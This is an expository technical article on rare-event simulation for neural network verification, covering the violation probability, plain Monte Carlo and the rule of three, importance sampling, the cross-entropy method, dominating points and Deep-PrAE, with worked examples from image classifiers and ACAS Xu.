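# Estimating very small violation probabilities of neural networks by rare-event simulation

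## The violation probability and why plain sampling cannot reach it

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that ordinary random sampling almost never produces. Engineers use it to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to neural networks. A network can behave as required on nearly every input in a region but misbehave on a tiny fraction of them, and rare-event simulation estimates that fraction.

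The size of the fraction matters to anyone deciding whether to use the network. An afternoon of testing will reveal a fault that affects one input in a hundred, but probably not one that affects one input in a billion. In a system that processes three thousand inputs a second, the rarer fault would still occur about every four days.

### Networks, properties and scores

The problem is defined for a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the network's output should have everywhere in that region. Inputs are assumed to be drawn from a probability distribution π₀ over the region, very often the uniform distribution. A score function s runs the network on an input x and turns the output into one number that measures how close x comes to violating the property. Throughout, x violates the property exactly when s(x) ≥ 0.

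Image classifiers give the most common example. Take a picture x′ that the classifier labels correctly, and let every pixel change by at most ε, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The network computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. Write z_i(x) for the logit of class i and c for the right class. The property is that the label stays c, and the score is the largest margin of a wrong class over the right one:

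s(x) = max over i ≠ c of ( z_i(x) − z_c(x) )

If the correct class has a logit of 4.0 and the other two have 3.2 and 1.5, the score is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8. The score reaches zero when the highest other logit equals that of the correct class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used this score in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, with π₀ uniform over the permitted pixel changes.

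The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original form was a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was large for certified avionics, so its developers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has six hidden layers with 300 units in total and five outputs, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest output. Katz and colleagues checked several properties, including property 2, which requires that when the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of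 conflict" never gets the highest output, which would rank it as the worst advisory. A suitable score is the output for "clear of conflict" minus the largest of the other four, and π₀ can be uniform over the box of distances, angles and speeds that the property covers.

The two examples differ in a way that will matter later. ACAS Xu has five input dimensions and a small colour image has thousands.

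### What p measures

The violation probability p is the probability that an input drawn from π₀ violates the property:

p = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ) = ∫ 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } π₀(x) dx

Here X is a random input with distribution π₀, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If π₀ is uniform, p is the share of the region's volume that violates. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls p the violation rate, and *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) calls it the adversarial density for images. Nobody has a formula for the integral, because the violating set can have almost any shape. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs exactly is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*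 (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes upper and lower bounds on p that hold with certainty, but for most large networks it is more practical to estimate p.

Formal verification, the older approach, determines whether the region contains any violating input, returning either a proof that there is none or a counterexample. For property 2, Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. (The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.) These results give no way to rank the 35 by how likely they are to violate the property. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy two-input network that violates its property at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points, or 87.7%. A verifier returns the same answer for this network as for one that fails on a single input in a billion. Verification can also be slow. Checking property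 1 on the ACAS Xu networks took the 2017 solver some 110 hours, and it still timed out on four of the 45. Later verifiers are much faster, though large image classifiers remain hard for them.

A network can also be graded by the distance from x′ to the nearest violation, but this measure may not agree with p. Suppose classifier A makes no mistakes within 80% of the permitted distance but gets most of the surrounding region wrong beyond that, while classifier B's only mistakes lie in one thin sliver that comes very close to x′. A is better by distance, even though B has the lower violation probability. Baluta and colleagues draw such a pair and note that B is preferable for randomized smoothing, a defence that labels an image by taking the most common answer over many noisy copies of it, because a thin sliver of mistakes can't change the most common answer. In practice the two measures tend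 to be correlated. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest pixel change at which the density of violations stayed below 10⁻³, and compared it with the smallest change at which a standard gradient-based attack succeeded. The correlation averaged 0.858 over their networks, with 25 images for each.

p also differs from one minus the accuracy. Accuracy is measured on one version of each of many test images, whereas p concerns many slightly different versions of one image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measurement for ResNet-18, a standard image network. Ordinary training gave 94.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it, lowered accuracy to 83.83%. But among the images that each network classified correctly,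 the share of randomly perturbed copies that kept their label was higher after adversarial training, at 99.63% compared with 97.64%.

### How much depends on the input distribution

A violation probability p is always defined relative to some π₀, and changing π₀ can change p a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, using another ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They kept the limit on pixel changes fixed at 16/255 and varied only how they generated the changes.

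| How the pixel changes arise | Labels that survive | Average p |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% | 2.79% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 4.72% |
| Laplace noise | 95.13% | 4.87% |
| Noise distribution fitted to cause errors | 76.29% | 23.71% |
| Deliberate search for a bad input (AutoAttack) | 0.00% | not applicable |

The three textbook noises give similar values of p. The fitted distribution also produces random noise within the same limit, but its p is about eight times as large as that of uniform noise. The last row instead shows the result of AutoAttack, a collection of attack algorithms that search for one bad input near each image. On this network, it found one for every image.

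This is the difference between an average-case question (how often does chance produce a violation?) and a worst-case question (can anyone produce one?). The definition of p can represent an attacker only as a distribution π₀ that puts all its probability on a single violating input, which makes p = 1 however small it was under uniform noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, robustness under the least favourable distribution in an allowed set lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under any one distribution in the set. It equals worst-case robustness if the set contains every distribution, including those concentrated on a single point.

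So a small p is weak evidence that a network is robust to inputs chosen on purpose. Training can lower p without improving the worst case. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on uniformly perturbed images, the share of noisy copies that kept their label rose from 97.64% to 99.12%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. Webb and colleagues, whose method is for inputs that arise by chance, acknowledge this limitation. They write that when there is a capable adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that the counterexamples may even lie in a set with probability zero under π₀.

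Even with no adversary about, π₀ is a guess at what the network will meet. A short calculation shows how much a wrong guess can cost. Suppose the true density of inputs is π₁, and π₁(x) ≤ K π₀(x) at every x. Integrating both sides over the violating set gives

p₁ ≤ K p

where p₁ is the violation probability under π₁. Say π₀ is uniform over the five-dimensional ACAS Xu box, and real encounters turn out to be uniform over a smaller box, half as wide in each dimension. Then K = 2⁵ = 32, and an estimate of 10⁻⁹ becomes at worst 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which many users could live with. Do the same to an image of 28 × 28 pixels and K = 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. The bound is then worthless, and a tiny p under uniform noise guarantees nothing about noise of another shape.

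### The cost of counting

Plain sampling, also known as crude or naive Monte Carlo, estimates p by drawing n independent inputs from π₀, running the network on each, and dividing the number of violations by n to get the estimate p̂. Each draw contributes 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws keeps the mean and divides the variance by n, so p̂ has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n).

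For a rare event that number is always small and tells one little. An error of 10⁻⁶ is excellent if p is 0.1 and hopeless if p is 10⁻⁹. The useful quantity is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value:

relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √( (1 − p) / (np) )

When p is small, the numerator is almost 1 and the relative error is about 1/√(np), so the precision depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of violations in the sample. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations. With p = 10⁻⁹, that means n ≈ 100/10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹ inputs. With n = 10⁹, the expected number of violations is only one, and the estimate is nearly useless. There is about a 37% chance of seeing no violations, which gives an estimate of zero, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one, which gives the correct value, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives at least double the correct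 value.

The formula doesn't contain the number of input dimensions, so plain sampling works no better or worse for a hundred thousand inputs than for five. This is its main advantage. It also needs nothing from the network except its outputs.

The time needed for 10¹¹ runs depends on the network. Baluta and colleagues report an average of 0.003 seconds per input for large photograph classifiers on one data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 10¹¹ inputs take nine and a half years. A thousand such processors would cut this to three and a half days, but would need nine and a half years for p = 10⁻¹². By contrast, Webb and colleagues put 10¹⁰ random inputs through a very small collision-detection network in about three minutes, so plain sampling can reach p = 10⁻⁹ on a network like that in half an hour. But those 10¹⁰ draws found no violation for 8 of the 172 properties that formal methods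 had shown the network could violate.

### When no violation turns up

Most users would settle for less than an estimate. They want to know that p is below some acceptable level, and a long run without violations seems to show it. How long must the run be? If the violation probability is p, one draw comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Let q be the level the user wants to rule out. If p were q or more, the chance of a clean run would be at most (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance should be no more than 0.05:

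(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3.0 / q

The last step uses ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q. If n sampled inputs produce no violations, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Claiming p < 10⁻⁹ at this confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ inputs without a violation. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Level of p | Inputs to estimate p within 10% | Clean inputs to claim p is lower, at 95% |
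|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 3 × 10³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁹ |

At 0.003 seconds each, the 3 × 10⁹ inputs still take more than a hundred days. The network's true violation probability p must also be well below the claimed 10⁻⁹ for the network to have a fair chance of passing. A run with no violations happens only 5% of the time if p is exactly 10⁻⁹, 74% of the time if p = 10⁻¹⁰, and about 97% of the time if p = 10⁻¹¹. If one violation appears among the n draws, the 95% upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

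The 95% describes the procedure. Someone who claims that p is below q whenever a run of this length has no violations will make that claim for at most one in twenty of the networks whose p is actually q or higher. The 95% is not the probability that this particular network's p is below q, which also depends on how plausible a low p was before the test.

Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they call insufficient to prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour. If all those encounters had been independent and none had shown a fault, the rule would give an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the chance of a fault per encounter, under whatever distribution generated them.

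No number of clean draws brings the upper limit on p to zero. For any n, a network with p = 1/(1000n) gives n clean draws about 99.9% of the time, and a perfect network always does, so sampling will almost never tell them apart. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) states more generally that statistical assessment cannot determine whether p is exactly zero or merely too small to estimate.

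A single violation, on the other hand, proves that the property does not hold over the whole region. Anyone can run the network on that input and check that s(x) ≥ 0, so the conclusion needs no confidence level, whether the input came from random sampling, an attack or a user report. If the score is strictly positive and the network's output varies continuously, as it does in the usual designs, then nearby inputs violate the property too, and p is above zero provided π₀ gives that neighbourhood some probability. However, one counterexample gives no estimate of how large p is unless one also knows how many draws from π₀ it took to find it.

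### Plain sampling as a formal test

Baluta and colleagues built PROVERO, a tool that uses plain sampling to test whether a network's violation probability p is at most a threshold θ. The user chooses θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO draws independent inputs, runs the network on them without examining its internals, and returns yes or no. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns yes if p ≤ θ and no if p > θ + η. It gives no guarantee for values of p in between.

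The straightforward way to do this is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold. Standard inequalities for averages of independent draws (Chernoff bounds) then call for 12 ln(1/δ)/η² inputs. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 that is over 55 million, which is a waste if p is actually nowhere near 0.1. PROVERO saves inputs by trying easier comparisons first. Its basic step takes two values θ₁ < θ₂ and distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂, with

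N = ( √(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂) )² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

inputs, a small number when the two values are far apart. As soon as a step rules out p > θ, PROVERO returns yes, and as soon as one rules out p ≤ θ + η it returns no. Failing both, it halves the intervals and tries again, down to the width η. Each step gets only a share of δ, so that the chances of error over all the steps add up to no more than δ. In the authors' worked case, with the settings above and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 inputs.

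With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = θ, the formula reduces to (2/θ) ln(1/δ), and the step returns yes only when the sample contains no violations. This is the rule of three again, with an extra factor of 2 because the Chernoff bound is looser than the exact calculation. For θ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 6 × 10⁹ inputs. Tit and colleagues call the violation probability below which the user accepts the network the critical probability, p_c, and note that the computation this approach needs grows in proportion to 1/p_c.

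PROVERO does well at larger thresholds. Baluta and colleagues ran it on 38 networks, the biggest with about 50 million hidden units, using thresholds between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. It gave a definite answer in at least 95% of cases. On the smaller networks, which read handwritten digits, the formal verifier ERAN was inconclusive for more than half the images once pixels could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO needed about 80,000 inputs per image on these networks at θ = 10⁻⁴, and about 658,000 on a large photograph classifier, VGG16, at θ = 10⁻³. However, a yes answer only rules out values of p above θ + η, and the runs at θ = 10⁻⁴ used a tolerance of η = 10⁻³, so the level they certify is 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the nominal threshold.

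Current comparisons of networks use even larger probabilities. PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 229 trained models on seven image datasets and has two measures of what they call probabilistic robustness. The first is the average of 1 − p, the probability that random noise leaves the label unchanged, over correctly classified test images. This average can mislead, since 99.6% may mean that every image has p = 0.4%, or that one image in 250 always fails and the rest never do. The second measure, which helps with this problem, is the share of those images for which p is at most ρ, with ρ set to 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. For the ordinarily trained ResNet-18, at a maximum pixel change of 0.03, the shares are 95.04%, 93.48% and 89.82%.

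The strictest setting thus tests whether an image has p ≤ 0.01. By the rule of three, 300 draws without a violation establish this at 95% confidence, so plain sampling is adequate here. But images with p = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁹ both pass, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

A better test cannot make 10⁻⁹ practical to verify if its only data are whether each independent draw from π₀ violates the property. Any useful test must accept a network that never violates the property, so it must also accept any other network that happens to produce no violations in n draws, because the data are identical. A network with p just above p_c does this with probability about (1 − p_c)ⁿ, and keeping that below δ takes roughly ln(1/δ)/p_c draws. At δ = 0.05 this is about 3/p_c, so the sample size given by the rule of three is also the minimum for any such test.

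To get below this minimum, a method has to draw inputs from a different distribution or use more than a yes or no from each run. Plain sampling does neither, so nearly all its runs are on typical inputs, and an input that scored −0.01 counts the same as one that scored −40, although the first was probably much closer to a violation.

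## Importance sampling: drawing from a different distribution and reweighting

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution q that produces violations often, then weights each input to correct for drawing from q instead of π₀. If q produces some kind of input a thousand times as often as π₀ does, each such input gets a weight of 1/1000.

### The estimator and its variance

The correction factor is the importance weight:

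w(x) = π₀(x) / q(x)

With n independent draws X₁, …, Xₙ from q, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × sum over i of 1{ s(Xᵢ) ≥ 0 } w(Xᵢ)

A draw that violates the property adds its weight instead of 1, while one that satisfies it adds nothing, as in plain sampling. The weight depends only on the two densities at x, so computing it takes no extra run of the network.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because q cancels:

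∫ 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } (π₀(x) / q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } π₀(x) dx = p

This requires q(x) to be above zero at every violating input that π₀ can produce. Any q that meets the condition gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance depends heavily on the choice:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × ( ∫ 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } π₀(x)² / q(x) dx − p² )

The integral becomes large if q is small somewhere in the violating set where π₀ is not. It is smallest when q is proportional to π₀ inside the violating set and zero outside it:

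q*(x) = 1{ s(x) ≥ 0 } π₀(x) / p

Under q* every draw is a violation and has weight exactly p, so the variance is zero. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that a single draw would give p exactly. Nobody can use q* directly, because its formula contains p, the probability being estimated. The practical problem is to find a distribution that is close to q* and that one can draw from.

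### A worked example

Let a single input x follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let it violate the property when x ≥ 6. The score is s(x) = x − 6 and the violation probability is p = 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the proposal, keep the standard deviation at 1 and move the mean to 6. The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities:

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 6)²/2) = exp(18 − 6x)

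About half the draws now violate. Suppose the first three are 5.4, 6.1 and 6.8. The first adds zero, the second adds e^(−18.6) = 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ and the third adds e^(−22.8) = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average of these three contributions is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is within a factor of three of p.

The number of draws needed follows from the variance formula. Write φ for the standard normal density and Z for a standard normal variable. Since φ(x) e^(−6x) = e¹⁸ φ(x + 6), the integral in the formula is

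∫ from 6 to ∞ of e^(18 − 6x) φ(x) dx = e³⁶ P(Z ≥ 12) = 7.66 × 10⁻¹⁸

Dividing the second moment of one draw's contribution by p² = 9.73 × 10⁻¹⁹ gives 7.87, and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance, 6.87. The relative error of an estimate from n draws is √(6.87/n), which falls to 10% at n = 687. Plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ draws for the same precision, roughly 150 million times as many.

The saving grows as the event gets rarer. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same proposal for a general threshold γ. The 7.87 then becomes e^(γ²) P(Z ≥ 2γ) / P(Z ≥ γ)², which grows only in proportion to γ. At γ = 10, where p is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, about 1,200 draws are enough.

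The choice of mean matters a great deal, as the same formula shows for other shifts with the threshold back at 6:

| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that violate | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 0.13% | 94,000 |
| 6 | 50% | 690 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 57,000 |
| 12 | almost all | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

With the mean at 12, nearly every draw violates, but the method is almost as slow as plain sampling because most of the violation probability lies just above 6, where this proposal hardly ever draws. Most runs of 10,000 draws would give an estimate below 10⁻¹⁴, about a hundred-thousandth of the true value. A rare run that included a draw at 6 would give that draw a weight of 1 and return an estimate of about 10⁻⁴, which is far too high. So a proposal that produces many violations can still be bad if it doesn't produce them in roughly the same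 proportions as π₀.

### Many inputs, and weights that degenerate

That requirement gets harder to meet as the number of inputs grows. If π₀ and q both draw d inputs independently, the weight is a product of d ratios, one per input, so small mismatches between π₀ and q multiply.

The example can be extended to d standard normal inputs, with a violation whenever the first is at least 6. If the proposal shifts the first input to mean 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the others each contribute a ratio of exactly 1, so it needs 690 draws whether d is 5 or 5,000. But suppose the proposal is slightly flawed and draws each of the other inputs with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Each flawed input then multiplies the 7.87 by 1.0154. Four of them make almost no difference, but 783 of them (an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs) multiply it by about 160,000. The weights become so uneven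 that a draw one standard deviation above the typical log-weight has about 4,000 times the weight of a draw one standard deviation below it. A few draws then supply nearly the whole estimate, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, turned the idea of mismatch into a number of draws. Let Y be a draw from the target q*, that is, a violating input as π₀ would produce it, and let ρ(x) = q*(x)/q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q* from q is the average log-ratio:

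D = E[ log ρ(Y) ]

It is zero when q equals the target and positive otherwise. Their theorem for rare events has two halves. If n = e^(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E| p̂/p − 1 | ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log ρ(Y) > D + t/2 )

and if n = e^(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P( p̂/p ≥ 1 − δ ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P( log ρ(Y) ≤ D − t/2 ) / (1 − δ)

When log ρ(Y) usually stays close to its average D, importance sampling needs a sample size of roughly e^D. A much larger sample gives an accurate estimate, while a much smaller one almost always underestimates the violation probability, which makes the network look safer than it is.

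Plain sampling fits the theorem. With q = π₀, the ratio ρ equals 1/p at every violating input, so D = log(1/p) and e^D = 1/p. For the normal proposal, e^D is about 6 when the mean is 6 and 1.5 × 10⁸ when the mean is 12. These values give only the scale of the required sample size. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 times e^D samples in both the plain case and the mean-6 case.

For the example with many inputs the results are:

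| Inputs | Draws for 10%, other inputs matched | e^D, other inputs with standard deviation 1.1 | Draws for 10%, other inputs with standard deviation 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 690 | 6 | 740 |
| 784 | 690 | 4,800 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 3,072 | 690 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.0 × 10²³ |

The last two columns differ so much because the last is calculated from the variance, which is dominated by extremely rare, enormous weights that never appear in a typical run. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore argue that sample sizes calculated from the variance are often far larger than good performance requires. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) instead uses the variance-type measure, tying the required sample size to the chi-squared divergence, which is the 6.87 above for the one-input example. On either measure, the number of draws needed to compensate for the flaw grows exponentially with the number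 of inputs.

Users don't know D, because computing it requires knowing the target, so they usually estimate the variance from the draws and stop when it looks small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound. For any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance has probably fallen below the tolerance, however bad the proposal. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the result is theoretical. They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate only when that average is small, for example below 1%. In the one-input example with the mean at 6, no violating draw can weigh more than e^(−18), so the share drops below 1% after about 1,500 draws. With the mean at 12, one draw usually supplies more than half of the total, even in a run of 10,000. This check can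 still miss a violating region that none of the draws reached.

### Is dimension itself the obstacle?

Webb and colleagues, whose method uses multilevel splitting, object that importance sampling scales poorly with dimension. The table partly supports this. A mismatched proposal performs very badly in high dimension, but the second column stays at 690 throughout, so high dimension does no harm if the proposal is right.

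*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when n is near e^D, which the earlier theorem leaves open. As violations get rarer or the problem gets larger, p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/n converges to 0, so n has to be much larger than the ratio ρ at nearly all violating inputs. The paper also considers standard normal inputs in any number of dimensions, with a violating set that lies beyond a flat boundary. For the normal distribution closest to the target, the divergence D tends to ½ log(2π/e), about 0.42, as p goes to zero, so e^D tends to about 1.5 for any number of inputs. The paper calls it an open question whether anything similar holds for violating sets of other shapes.

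Using that proposal requires knowing the direction of the boundary. A formula by Beh and colleagues shows how much an error in that direction increases e^D. Suppose the boundary is at distance 6, and the proposal has standard deviation 1 in every direction and its mean at the best distance along the chosen direction. An error of 10 degrees then multiplies e^D by 1.8, 30 degrees by about 115, and 60 degrees by 1.5 million. A random guess has a fair chance of landing within 30 degrees of the correct direction in two dimensions, but in a thousand dimensions almost every random direction is close to a right angle from it.

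The objection about dimension is therefore that a good sampling distribution is hard to find. With many inputs, a method has to identify the direction in which violations lie and avoid small errors in all the other directions. The methods for neural networks differ mainly in how they search.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, the most general of these, treats the network as a black box. It picks q from a family with adjustable parameters, such as the normal distributions, and looks for the member with the smallest divergence D. It can't draw from the target, so it works in rounds. Each round draws inputs from the current q and sets a temporary threshold that a sizable share of the scores exceed, such as a tenth. It then refits the parameters to the draws above that threshold, weighting each by π₀/q. For normal distributions, the new mean and covariance are the weighted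 mean and covariance of those draws. When the temporary threshold reaches zero, the score at which violations begin, the method refits once more and makes fresh draws for the final estimate.

In the one-input example, with the standard deviation held at 1 and sampling noise ignored, the first threshold is x = 1.28. Draws from a standard normal that exceed 1.28 average 1.76, so the mean moves to 1.76. The next two thresholds are 3.04 and 4.60, which move the mean to 3.32 and then 4.80. More than a tenth of the draws then exceed 6, so the fourth round uses 6 as its threshold and ends with a mean of 6.16. With 1,000 draws per round, the search takes 4,000 runs of the network.

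Refitting the standard deviation as well carries a risk. In this example, the fitted variance would shrink to about 0.024. This gives the normal distribution with the smallest D, and typical estimates from it are good. But its density falls off much faster than π₀ beyond 6, so the weights there have no upper limit. The results of Beh and colleagues imply that the variance of the weights is infinite, so an error bar computed from the sample variance would be unreliable.

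The method also depends on the family containing a distribution close to the target. Arief and colleagues tested it on a two-input problem with p as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. A single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was under 5%, because it was concentrated on only one of the two violating regions. A mixture of two normals did well, but the user had to know to choose two.

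Renganathan and Booth adapt the proposal differently, for simulators that take so much computation that only a few hundred runs are feasible. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untried inputs together with its uncertainty, and use its predictions to compute a probability of violation at each input. The proposal is proportional to π₀ times that probability, with some draws from π₀ mixed in so that the search keeps covering the whole region. Every run is used both to fit the model and to compute the estimate. They prove that the proposal converges to the perfect one as the number of runs grows. The proposal relies on a kernel density estimate, which builds a density by placing a small bump at each sampled point. The number of points this requires grows rapidly with the number of inputs, so the approach suits a controller with a handful of inputs better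 than an image classifier.

### Dominating points

If the user can read the network's weights, optimisation can replace this trial and error. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the input is normally distributed and that the network is piecewise linear. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(x, 0), are piecewise linear.

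Their method centres proposals on dominating points. Start with standard normal inputs, and let a be the violating input closest to the origin, which is also the most probable one. If q is the normal distribution with its mean moved to a, the weight is

w(x) = exp( −|a|²/2 − a·(x − a) )

The plane through a at right angles to the line from the origin divides the input space in two. For every x on the side away from the origin, a·(x − a) ≥ 0, so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). If the whole violating set lies on that side, this bound applies to every violating draw. Since p is also roughly exp(−|a|²/2), apart from a factor that changes much more slowly, the bound is not far above p, which keeps the relative error moderate. In the one-input example, a = 6 and the bound is e^(−18) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

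Unlike a convex violating set, which always lies on the far side of its plane, a network's violating set usually extends to the near side, where a violating input can have an enormous weight. The remedy is to find more dominating points until the far sides of their planes together cover the whole set, and to sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred on those points. *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) introduced a loop for doing this with networks, and the later paper extends it to more kinds of layer. For normal inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, the loop runs as follows.

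1. Start with an empty list of dominating points.
2. Among all violating inputs, find the one that minimises (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). This is the most probable violating input. Call it a₁ and add it to the list.
3. Cut away the far side of a₁, meaning every x with (a₁ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a₁) ≥ 0.
4. Find the most probable violating input in what remains, add it to the list, and cut away its far side too.
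5. Repeat until no violating input remains. Then draw from an equal mixture of the normal distributions N(aᵢ, Σ), and weight each violating draw by π₀ divided by the density of the mixture.

The hard part is searching "all violating inputs" of a neural network. The two papers write the network as a set of linear constraints, using one yes-or-no variable z for each ReLU unit. If the value x entering a unit lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, its output y = max(x, 0) is the only solution of

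y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u z,  y ≤ x − l (1 − z),  z = 0 or 1

The constraints force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Linear layers need no extra variables, and Bai and colleagues give similar encodings for convolution and pooling layers. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such programs at moderate sizes.

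Some formal verifiers also represent a network this way. If the solver proves in step 2 that no solution exists, it has proved that the network never violates the property. As in verification, the problem is NP-hard, so solving time can grow exponentially with the number of units, and the loop has to solve it once for every dominating point.

Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee for the mixture as the event becomes rarer, which they model by replacing the condition s(x) ≥ 0 with s(x) ≥ γ and increasing γ. The probability p then shrinks exponentially in γ, while the second moment of a draw's contribution, divided by p², grows at most polynomially. To keep the same relative error, the mixture therefore needs at most polynomially more draws as γ increases, whereas plain sampling needs exponentially more. The proof assumes normal inputs (or a mixture of normals), a function with finitely many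 linear pieces, and a positive probability of exceeding every γ. It also requires the loop to have found every dominating point. Because the guarantee only covers growth in γ, it doesn't give the number of draws needed for a given network at γ = 0.

The experiments are small. Huang and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 150 hidden units whose output exceeds the threshold in two separate regions. The loop found one dominating point for each region, and 50,000 draws from the mixture gave about the same precision as 200,000 from another importance sampling proposal, uniform over the box containing both. Bai and colleagues report that finding the first dominating point took less than half a second for networks with two inputs and 150 to 200 hidden units.

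Their most realistic test used data from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten measurements describing each image. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and classified 87% of the test data correctly. They added normal noise to one correctly classified input, with a variance between 0.03 and 0.1 per measurement, and estimated the probability that the label changed. Even for this small network, the loop needed 217 rounds of optimisation and returned 217 dominating points. Using 50,000 draws gave tight 95% confidence intervals at every noise level. Neither paper tests a network close in size to an image classifier.

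The assumption of normal inputs also matters because π₀ is often uniform. The standard conversion draws z from the standard normal distribution and applies the normal distribution function to each coordinate to get a uniform number between 0 and 1. But that function is curved, so the combined system is no longer piecewise linear and the exact encoding fails.

### Deep-PrAE: a guaranteed upper bound

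Some systems cannot be written as a set of constraints, such as a driving program running inside a traffic simulator. Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation) for these cases. It learns a simple approximation of the violating set, finds its dominating points, and gives an upper bound on p instead of an estimate of p.

An upper bound is safe only if the stand-in contains the whole violating set. Training an ordinary classifier on examples doesn't guarantee this, so the method also assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that when all coordinates are zero or positive, if an input x violates the property, so does every input at least as large as x in every coordinate. For example, suppose the coordinates measure how hard the car ahead brakes at successive moments. If one braking pattern causes a collision, a pattern with braking at least as hard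 at every moment should cause one too.

Under this assumption, if a sampled input x is safe, then every input in the box between the origin and x is also safe, since a violation anywhere in the box would imply one at x. The union of these boxes over all safe samples therefore contains no violations.

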